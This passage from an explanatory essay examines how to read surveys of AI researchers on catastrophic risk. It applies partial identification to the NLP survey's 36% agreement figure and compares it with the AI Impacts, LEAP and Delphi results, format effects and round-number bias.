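Gaps between groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the NLP survey, women and people from underrepresented minorities were more likely than other respondents to agree that a catastrophe was plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups are more pessimistic about our ability to manage dangerous technology, perhaps because technology has already harmed them disproportionately. That would give them a higher credence in catastrophe. But people who have seen others dismiss harms to their own group might also have a lower threshold for calling a risk plausible. The gaps are statistically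 significant, but a significance test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The best comparisons use the same people, wording and occasion. The survey's two items on an NLP winter come close, with 30% agreeing that they expect one within ten years and 62% within thirty. If respondents agreed whenever they thought a winter was about 50% likely or more, then roughly a third put the probability below that for ten years but at or above it for thirty. Two agree/disagree items can support this fairly precise conclusion because "I expect" has a clearer threshold than "plausible" and only the deadline changed.

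### Partial identification

Economists call this approach *partial identification*. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one. Here, the quantity is the mean credence, and the remaining values are those between 0.4% and 68%. Researchers had calculated such ranges for particular problems since at least the 1930s, and Manski and others developed the idea into a general method from the late 1980s.

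In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes sampling error, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even if the sample were infinitely large. Better data can still reduce identification problems.

Missing answers are a standard example, and they affect the 36% itself, which excludes people who gave a non-answer, such as saying they knew too little. If these people made up almost 20% of respondents, the most the published results allow, then about 29% of all 327 respondents agreed. Had everyone been forced to choose, the share could have been anywhere from 29%, if none of the people left out agreed, to 49%, if all of them did. Leaving them out amounts to assuming they would have split the same way as everyone else.

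The same calculation is almost useless for the whole field because about 95% of the 6,323 eligible researchers are missing from the results. If we assume nothing about their views, the share of the field that would have agreed could be anywhere from 2% to 97%. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but Cochran later decided that its results were too imprecise to be useful.

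Manski accepts that many researchers dislike wide ranges, but thinks they should report them anyway and then show how each further assumption narrows them. He calls the cost of doing so the Law of Decreasing Credibility, by which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The NLP survey illustrates it well:

| Assumption added | Mean credence |
|---|---|
| Thresholds are between 1% and 50% | 0.4% to 68% |
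| Everyone's threshold is 10% | 3.6% to 42% |
| No optimist has a credence above 50% | 3.6% to 31% |
| Those who agree have a credence of 30%, and the rest 2% | 12% |

The 12% depends almost entirely on numbers invented for the last row, so it isn't a finding of the survey. Other numbers would fit the survey equally well and give 5% or 25%. The range of 0.4% to 68% is much less striking, but even people who disagree strongly about AI could accept it.

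The middle of a range is not a best guess either. Nothing in the survey makes 34%, the midpoint between 0.4% and 68%, more likely than 3%, even though it is close to the 36% who agreed. *Bounding MrP* (2026), which applies partial identification to estimates of local public opinion, also warns that bounds cannot show which of the values inside them is most credible. Partial identification can give narrow bounds, as it did in both of that paper's applications. The NLP survey's bounds are wide because people could mean so many things by "plausible" and because an agree/disagree item records so little.

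We can't check the threshold model against the truth for AI catastrophe, but Manski has checked a version of it on predictions that people made about themselves. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski, 1989) assumes that people know the true probability that they will do something, and that they all share a threshold of 50%, saying they expect to do it if the probability is higher than that. If everyone has a 51% chance of working next year, everyone will say they expect to work but only about 51% will, a gap of 49 points even though nobody has made a mistake.

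Demographers often overlooked this. In a 1970 survey of American women, 40.5% said they intended to have more children, and 34% had one within five years. The demographers who reported these figures looked for reasons the women had misjudged the future. On Manski's account, a gap that size needs no explanation, because when 40.5% say yes, the share who go on to have a child can be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

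Manski then tested the model on thousands of young Americans who had said in fall 1973 what they expected to be doing a year later. Among the men, 43% expected to be taking academic courses. The model allows a true figure of 22% to 72%, and 33% were taking them. But 17% of the men expected to be taking vocational courses, for which the model allows 9% to 59%, and only 5% were. The samples were so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. Manski deliberately offered no explanation, but perhaps many of the men said they "expected" to take a course when they thought it fairly unlikely, or overestimated their chances.

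This result is a reason to be wary of calculating credences from the 36%. The students were asked about their own lives over the next year, and "expect" is a clearer word than "plausible", but the simple model still failed for some of the answers. Manski also considered surveys that let people answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". He noted that if people use different cutoffs for these answers, and the researcher doesn't know the cutoffs, the answers are difficult to interpret. Answers to the NLP survey are difficult to interpret for much the same reason.

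### A probability reported as a share of experts

People also confuse shares and probabilities when a survey asks for probabilities. In fall 2023, the research organization AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer to a question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%. The news site Decrypt reported this as a share of experts. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, other headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines at least treated the 5% as a probability, though they made it sound as if all the researchers had given the same answer.

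A median estimate of 5% means that at least half of the respondents put the chance of extinction at 5% or higher. If instead only 5% of experts expected extinction, the other 95% might all think the chance was zero. If everyone who answered 5% or higher had been willing to call an event with a 5% chance plausible, at least 50% of respondents would have agreed on an agree/disagree item, ten times the figure in Decrypt's version.

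### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The opposite mistake led to a dispute in late 2025 over a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict the future. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 experts. In one question, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at that time that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

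In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the forum user Yarrow Bouchard objected that the experts had forecast a share of votes, which is not a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, her chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it almost certainly isn't 55%. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. They will all know by then, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, and someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might reasonably answer 100%.

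In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal separated three questions that the LEAP report had mixed up. The report's main text implied that experts had given the probability of rapid progress, while a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". The survey had asked what share of panelists would choose it.

The answers can differ even if an expert reasons perfectly. Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 10% chance that the panel's most common answer is wrong, whether or not progress is rapid. Her probability that "rapid" is the most common answer is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 28%.

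To forecast the share of votes, she also needs to estimate how divided the panel will be. If she expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% to choose it otherwise, her best answer is 35%, the average of the two weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. This is because the institute's scoring rule penalizes the square of each error. If the rule instead penalized the size of each error, her best answer would be 20%. With the same opinion about AI, she could correctly answer 23%, 28%, 35% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring.

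The institute's original wording would have been accurate if experts had aimed for the best score and been sure that the panel would be unanimous and correct. An expert who saw a 23% chance of rapid progress would then have expected, on average, 23% of the votes to go to "rapid". But a panel of hundreds is unlikely to be unanimous about scenarios that mix software, novels, household robots and cures for cancer.

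Some respondents may also have answered a different question from the one asked. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, admitted misreading the question. titotal argues that we can therefore never be sure what the 23% means, since some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted votes.

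The institute sensibly asked about votes, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and then nobody could score a direct forecast. Counting how many panelists choose each option will be easy. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the question can provide useful information even when a stubborn expert will call progress rapid whatever happens, because he still has to predict his colleagues' answers. titotal replied that an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random. Karger thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest.

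The institute corrected the wording within weeks. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. It also reports that 23% of experts predicted that AI would master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. A computer-generated summary in the comments below the announcement still states that the experts assign "only a 23% chance" to rapid progress.

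## Comparing agreement with surveys that asked for numbers

Other researchers have asked AI experts for probabilities directly, and their results narrow the range of thresholds that could explain the 36%. If NLP researchers had the same credences as the AI researchers who answered a larger survey in 2023, and all shared one threshold for "plausible", that threshold would have been between 10% and 24%. But the AI researchers were asked about a different event, and experts' probabilities vary a great deal with the size of the disaster and with which experts are surveyed.

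### The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results of AI Impacts' 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the survey whose median Decrypt misreported. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of the roughly 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

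Grace and colleagues tried harder than the NLP survey team to avoid attracting people with strong views on the subject. They offered everyone $50 for a task that took about 16 minutes, and their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) also compared random samples of people who did and did not respond. Researchers in industry and those with at least 1,000 citations responded less often than others, but neither group gave very different answers about the risk. Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most of the people invited still did not respond, and we don't know how they would have answered.

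To keep the survey short, the team randomly gave respondents different questions. The 1,321 people who answered the general question on extinction estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared these answers with those of language models and calculated that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

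These are still the newest results in the series. In July 2025, the forum user AlexChalk asked for something more recent (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Grace replied that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. The AI Impacts blog listed none in January 2026, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers that November. AI has advanced a lot since 2023, so these figures are better evidence of what NLP researchers may have thought in 2022 than of what experts think now.

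### Why the mean is three times the median

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.4%, almost the same as in the real survey. Changing the 70% answer to 100% would raise the mean to 19.4% but leave the median at 5%. Low answers can't balance the high ones, because an answer can be at most 5 points below the median but up to 95 points above it.

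In the real survey, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so that half contributed at most 2.5 points of the 16.2% mean. The other half must have averaged at least 27%. About one respondent in 20 gave 70% or more, and their answers contributed at least 3.5 points, over a fifth of the mean.

The median describes the typical AI researcher's answer, while the mean is better suited to combining the answers into one probability if we trust every researcher equally. To estimate a threshold for "plausible", we need to know what share of researchers gave each number or a higher one.

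### The threshold that would produce 36% agreement

On the general question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or higher. If the NLP researchers had held the same credences and all used 10% as their threshold for "plausible", 47% of them would have agreed that a catastrophe was plausible. Only 36% did, so if their credences were the same, their shared threshold must have been higher than 10%.

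The spread of the answers gives an upper limit. The middle half of them spanned 19 points. The bottom of that range can't be above the median of 5%, so the top can't be above 24%. No more than a quarter of respondents answered above the top of the range, so a threshold above 24% would have produced at most 25% agreement. The threshold that matches 36% agreement is therefore above 10% and no higher than 24%.

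People's preference for round numbers makes it hard to be more exact. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or less and 47% gave 10% or more, so at most about 3% gave a number in between. Many probably answered exactly 10%. If more than 11% did, raising the threshold from 10% to 10.1% would cut agreement from 47% to below 36%, and no threshold would produce exactly 36%. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces free code by Tom Adamczewski for analyzing them, so anyone can count how many people gave each number.

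Other questions in the survey lead to similar estimates. The share who gave at least 10% was 51% when the question specified that humans would be unable to control AI, and 41% when it set a 100-year deadline. Grace and colleagues also asked all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. For "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction, 58% gave at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10% and about 10% gave at least 25%. On this question, a threshold just above 10% would match the 36%.

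These estimates are much narrower than the range of 1% to 50% that we had to allow when we knew only how people use similar words. On the general question, at least 50% of researchers would have agreed if they had all used a threshold of 1%, and no more than 25% if they had all used a threshold of 50%. A mixture of the two thresholds could still fit. Suppose 75% of researchers had a credence of at least 1%, and 10% had a credence of at least 50%. If two fifths of them used the low threshold and the rest used the high one, regardless of their credences, 36% would agree (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 10%).

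### What was not equal

So far we have assumed that the NLP researchers' credences in a nuclear-scale catastrophe matched the AI researchers' credences in extinction or disempowerment. If the NLP researchers' credences were higher, their threshold must have been higher too. For example, doubling every credence would raise a threshold of 15% to 30%.

| Difference | NLP item | Expert Survey, general question | Effect on the estimated threshold |
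|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | raises it |
| Cause | decisions made by AI systems | future AI advances | lowers it |
| Deadline | this century | none | lowers it slightly |
| Date | May and June 2022 | October 2023 | leaves it alone or raises it |
| Respondents | NLP researchers | authors from across AI | unclear |

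Severity is probably the most important difference. Many disasters at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war would leave most people alive and in charge of their future. A researcher whose probabilities are consistent should therefore give the NLP survey's catastrophe a higher probability than human extinction or loss of control over the future, unless she thinks AI is almost certain not to cause a disaster between the two in severity.

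The difference in cause has the opposite effect. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, that would count as extinction caused by AI advances, but perhaps not as a catastrophe caused by decisions that AI systems made. An NLP researcher who worried mainly about terrorists using AI could have given a high probability on the general question and still disagreed with the NLP item.

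The effect of a deadline is easier to measure, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to the general question or the 100-year version. With the deadline, the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%. The median stayed at 5%. Most researchers who expected such a disaster seem to have expected it within a century.

The difference in dates also seems to matter less than one might expect, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. AI Impacts had run a nearly identical survey from June to August 2022, just as the NLP survey was finishing. The median answer to the general question was also 5% in 2022, and the mean was 15.7%, though only 149 people answered. On the question about long-run effects, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance in 2022, ten percentage points more than in 2023. Matching the 36% from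 the NLP survey would therefore require a higher probability threshold with the 2022 answers to that question.

There is little evidence on whether NLP researchers are more or less worried than other AI researchers. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at two conferences in 2022, and added four other outlets in 2023. Those who had published in the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample, which suggests that a researcher's branch of AI makes little difference. Geography may matter more. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Few of the NLP respondents lived in Asia, so they may have thought catastrophe somewhat less likely than the AI Impacts respondents did. But we don't know where the NLP respondents had studied, and many researchers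 move abroad after their first degree.

We can say least about the difference in severity from the Expert Survey alone, because Grace and colleagues did not ask for the probability of a disaster worse than ordinary harm but short of extinction.

### Small and large disasters in one panel

To learn how much severity matters, we need the same people's answers about disasters of different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, for such answers in the panel's ninth round, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The experts include leading AI scientists, policy researchers and people who run AI companies, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The table shows the experts' median answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

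| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | – | 62% | – |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The larger catastrophe is one that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Slow progress means that by 2030 AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means that it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

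The median expert considers the smaller event at least 12 times as probable as the larger one by 2050 even if progress is rapid, and 62 times as probable if progress is slow. The experts most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and it is not obvious how either would kill 800 million people.

If these experts all used a threshold of 20% for "plausible", at least half would agree that AI could plausibly cause a harmful event by 2050, but no more than half would agree about the larger catastrophe, even if they assumed rapid progress. A journalist could report that most experts find an "AI disaster" plausible or that most do not, depending on which disaster the survey described. The NLP item at least made clear that the disaster had to be enormous.

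The institute's summary gives no figure for the larger catastrophe without assuming a particular pace of progress, but we can estimate a range for the overall figure. If every expert considers the risk lowest under slow progress and highest under rapid progress, each expert's overall credence must lie between those two estimates. The median overall credence that the catastrophe will happen by 2100 must then lie between the medians for slow and rapid progress, which are 2% and 10%.

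To narrow this further, we need to know how likely the experts consider each pace of progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier round, the average forecast gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. These are forecasts of how panelists will vote, so they are only a rough substitute for probabilities. If we use them anyway and assume a risk of between 2% and 10% with moderate progress, the overall figure for 2100 is between 4% and 8%. It would be higher if the experts have since come to consider rapid progress more likely.

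### Catastrophe within five years

Another group of experts gave much higher figures for a much closer date. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm of different severities between late 2025 and late 2030. The panel came from 37 countries and included academics, government officials and people from industry and civil society, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading each other's reasons.

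Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest figure among the five risks they rated most severe was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Even assuming that governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts gave every one of them more than a 5% chance.

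The median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if AI progress is rapid, compared with the Delphi panel's 21.5%. Different definitions may partly explain the gap. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to something like democracy or privacy on the scale of a whole civilization. A single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. Under this definition, an expert who expected AI to cause one extremely expensive cyberattack and no deaths could have given a high probability.

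LEAP's question about the smaller event is a fairer comparison because it has the same financial threshold. The median expert gave that event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, close to the Delphi panel's 21.5%. Most of the apparent contradiction disappears when the two panels consider events of a similar size.

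Some difference remains. LEAP's event needs only 50 deaths and can have any AI-related cause, so its estimate should be higher than the estimate for a catastrophe from one of the Delphi study's 24 risks. One possible reason it isn't is that Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few very high answers can raise, as happened in the Expert Survey. They also warn that experts may have concentrated on the kind of harm that was easiest to picture, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

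The Delphi results are a poor guide to what NLP researchers might have thought about a disaster as bad as nuclear war, because the Delphi definition includes far less severe disasters and its deadline leaves out about 70 years of the century.

### Who answers

Estimates can depend as much on which experts are asked as on which event they are asked about. In February 2026, the organizers of a small conference on existential risk asked leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the lowest was 5%, the same as the median answer in the Expert Survey.

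Part of this gap arises because the question didn't mention AI, so it also covered other causes, such as engineered pandemics. The median LEAP expert attributes about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid. As a rough adjustment, two thirds of 25% is about 17%, which is still more than three times the Expert Survey's median.

The rest probably has more to do with who attends such a conference. People rarely make a career of preventing extinction if they consider it very unlikely. If the attendees had used a 10% threshold, at least three quarters would have called extinction or disempowerment plausible, compared with 41% of the AI researchers who answered the 100-year question.

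Some attendees also explained how they interpreted disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Someone with that view could give a high probability to "extinction or disempowerment" and still disagree that a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible. This weakens the argument that the NLP item must describe the more probable event, but only for people who think humanity could lose control and still do well.

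Volunteers from the public can give even higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. The organizers adapted the Expert Survey's general question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. Self-selection may explain only part of the gap, because the audience also answered more than two years later than the researchers and picked from ranges of probabilities instead of writing a number.

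The Expert Survey shows a milder version of the same pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it only a little. People may become more worried as they learn more, or worried people may spend more time thinking about the question.

The NLP survey also relied on volunteers, but few of its questions concerned advanced AI, so strong feelings about catastrophe were probably a less common reason to take part than at the conference or the Harvard event. That makes the NLP respondents more like the Expert Survey's AI researchers than like either of those groups.

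### The closest match

LEAP's question about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity describes the event most like the one in the NLP item. That would be more than 800 million deaths, on the scale many people would expect from an all-out nuclear war, and both deadlines fall around 2100. But LEAP's panel includes many people who are not AI researchers, and it answered four years after the NLP survey. The institute's summary also gives only median answers for two possible futures, so we can't calculate how many experts would have agreed at a given threshold.

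The Expert Survey's 100-year question is the better match for estimating the threshold. Its 655 respondents were published AI researchers who answered about 16 months after the NLP survey closed, and its deadline was only 23 years later than the NLP survey's. Forty-one percent of them gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with the 36% of NLP researchers who agreed. The middle half of their answers spanned about 20 points, so by the same reasoning as before, the threshold that matches 36% is above 10% and no higher than 25%.

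The main weakness of this match is that extinction or permanent disempowerment is more extreme than a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. If NLP researchers considered the lesser catastrophe twice as probable, the threshold could be from 20% to 50%. The estimate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, and it does not apply to respondents who used "plausible" without any probability in mind.

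The match is still close enough to correct a common misreading of the 36%. The median answer to the 100-year question was 5%, even though 41% of respondents gave 10% or more. So more than a third of a group can easily call a catastrophe plausible while its typical member gives it about a 5% chance. LEAP's medians for a catastrophe closer in size to nuclear war were similar, at 2% to 10%.

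## How far experts' numerical answers can be trusted

Experts' numerical estimates are more informative than their agreement that a catastrophe is plausible, but they are still rough because they depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, average answers about outcomes like human extinction ranged from 9% to 19%, depending on the wording. In an experiment with members of the public, a bigger change to the question made the median answer 600,000 times smaller. We don't know how that change would affect AI experts' answers.

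A *format effect* is a change in people's numerical answers caused by how the answer is requested, such as a percentage or "1 in X". A bookmaker who has worked out that a horse has a 5% chance of winning will give equivalent answers whether asked for a percentage or for odds. But a researcher who has never tried to put a number on AI catastrophe may have to come up with one while filling in the form, and the format can then influence it.

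### A narrower event with a higher probability

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment in three ways, and put each version to a different random group. Almost everyone also answered about long-run effects, and the table compares the two sets of answers.

| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
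| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the respondents asked about loss of control gave higher answers on average. Chance differences between the randomly assigned groups would produce a gap this large between the means less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves, but some of them can't have been reporting a settled credence. The mention of control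 probably reminded them of a way that extinction could happen.

A small shift in answers doubled the median from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, passing one half, and hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median jumped straight from one to the other.

The low mean in the last row is also odd. That question was conditional on machines one day outdoing people at every task, which should have made extinction seem more likely, if anything. Seeing four other outcomes listed may have reminded respondents of other ways things could turn out. Some may also have thought that humanity could lose control without an extremely bad result.

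Wording affected dates even more. Grace and colleagues combined the answers and found a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though the two events are very similar. For outperforming people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away when people had to name the year, compared with 34 when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

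### The survey's critics

Some AI researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will surpass people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

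The results don't suggest that either feature raised the answers. Only the question about long-run effects required the assumption that Dietterich disliked, and it had the lowest mean answer of the four. The question about losing control came closest to naming a mechanism, as van Erven wanted, and it had the highest mean. Neither comparison tests the broader complaint that asking about extinction at all makes it seem a serious prospect.

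Critics also questioned who took part in the survey and who paid for it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that Grace and colleagues had not invited people from the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected senior researchers with full inboxes would be less likely to reply. Others noted that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on extinction risks from AI.

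Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered many such criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She considers the 15% response rate normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but would predict about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. Grace also sees little reason to please funders, because she finds it easy to raise money for this work. Much of that money goes to respondents to reduce bias.

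Hardly anyone quit the survey because of the questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

Bias from people who never opened the survey is harder to assess. But respondents who had thought little about the subject probably didn't join out of concern about extinction, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not create the headline figure, though it doesn't show how many skeptics stayed away, as Dietterich did.

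Grace has only a little evidence about that. Twelve people who declined the 2024 survey gave their reasons, and two of them mentioned fearing the consequences of this kind of research. Grace thinks opinions like these might account for at most 10% of non-respondents, which would be 8.5% of everyone invited. At most 45% of respondents gave an answer below 5%. If all of the 8.5% had credences below 5%, and everyone else invited thought like the respondents, just under half of the whole group would have been below 5%, and the median would only just have stayed the same.

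Dietterich's most serious criticism is that few respondents do a careful risk analysis before answering. Grace largely agrees. She describes the numbers as rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated work, and lists experts' inconsistent answers to differently worded questions among the survey's main weaknesses. She still defends asking, because the answers disprove the claim, which people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

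### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The largest known effect of question format on estimates of AI risk comes from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates. Most were from the UK and the US, according to a post written with Bridget Williams. When asked for percentages, they gave a median estimate of 2% for AI causing human extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause.

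The institute then gave people from the same group a different form, which listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%, and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%.

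The experiment changed both the list of examples and the format of the answer, so it can't show how much each contributed. Three earlier experiments on everyday hazards suggest that both matter. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), people gave very different estimates depending on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Seeing the risks of other events didn't remove this difference, but it did make people less likely to greatly overestimate rare events.

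One reason may be that small percentages sound less alarming than the equivalent frequencies. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as a smaller risk than one that affects 1 in 20 people. Someone who wants to say that extinction is very unlikely may therefore be willing to answer "1%" but find "1 in 100" too frightening, and so choose a much larger X when asked for a "1 in X" chance.

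The examples may also have influenced people's answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one left. Karger could not tell whether they had a poor grasp of small numbers or just wanted to say that the risk was tiny. Either way, neither "1 in 30 million" nor 2% was a settled credence.

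Karger saw the opposite problem in an interview with Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. He recalled that Khan called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) notes that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. This is a reason to trust the lower figures only if extinction from AI is a rare event, which is what we want to find out. Reference events can also push an estimate up. In the same interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that less than one American in a million dies from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered.

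A more general reason to distrust very small numbers is that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Suppose an expert has an argument that AI cannot cause extinction, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is. Her overall probability should be at least 1 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times as high as 1 in 30 million.

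By September 2024 the institute had not tried the second form on AI experts or experienced forecasters, and a year later Grace knew of no other study that had found a similar effect. Grace doubts that experts who answer 5% mean something minuscule, because a person whose true estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. The experiment weakens that argument, since the graduates' median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Grace's stronger argument is that people who think about AI risk for a long time must come across other rare events, yet the respondents who had thought most about it gave slightly higher numbers than the rest.

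If the experts' low answers fell sharply, the median would fall sharply too, but the mean would hardly change because the low answers contribute little to it. On the Expert Survey's general question, the mean would still be above 13%.

### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

The mean has a different weakness because some people answer 50% when they have no idea. In the late 1990s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin drew attention to the surplus of 50% answers in surveys that ask for probabilities. People often say "fifty-fifty" to mean "who knows?", so they may write 50% without judging the event to be as likely as not.

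To use an invented figure, if 8% of the respondents to the general question answered 50% in this sense, they would contribute 4 points of the 16.2% mean. Without them, the mean would be 13.3% and the median would stay at 5%. Even a count of the 50% answers wouldn't show how many of those people really thought extinction was as likely as not.

Using words instead of numbers doesn't stop answers from bunching at 50%. In an experiment by Mandel and Irwin (2023), 1,202 people interpreted probabilities expressed as words, numbers or both, and their answers bunched at 50% more when they saw only words. Researchers can also tell respondents what 50% means. The instructions for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, stated that 50% means an event is "equally likely as unlikely" to occur.

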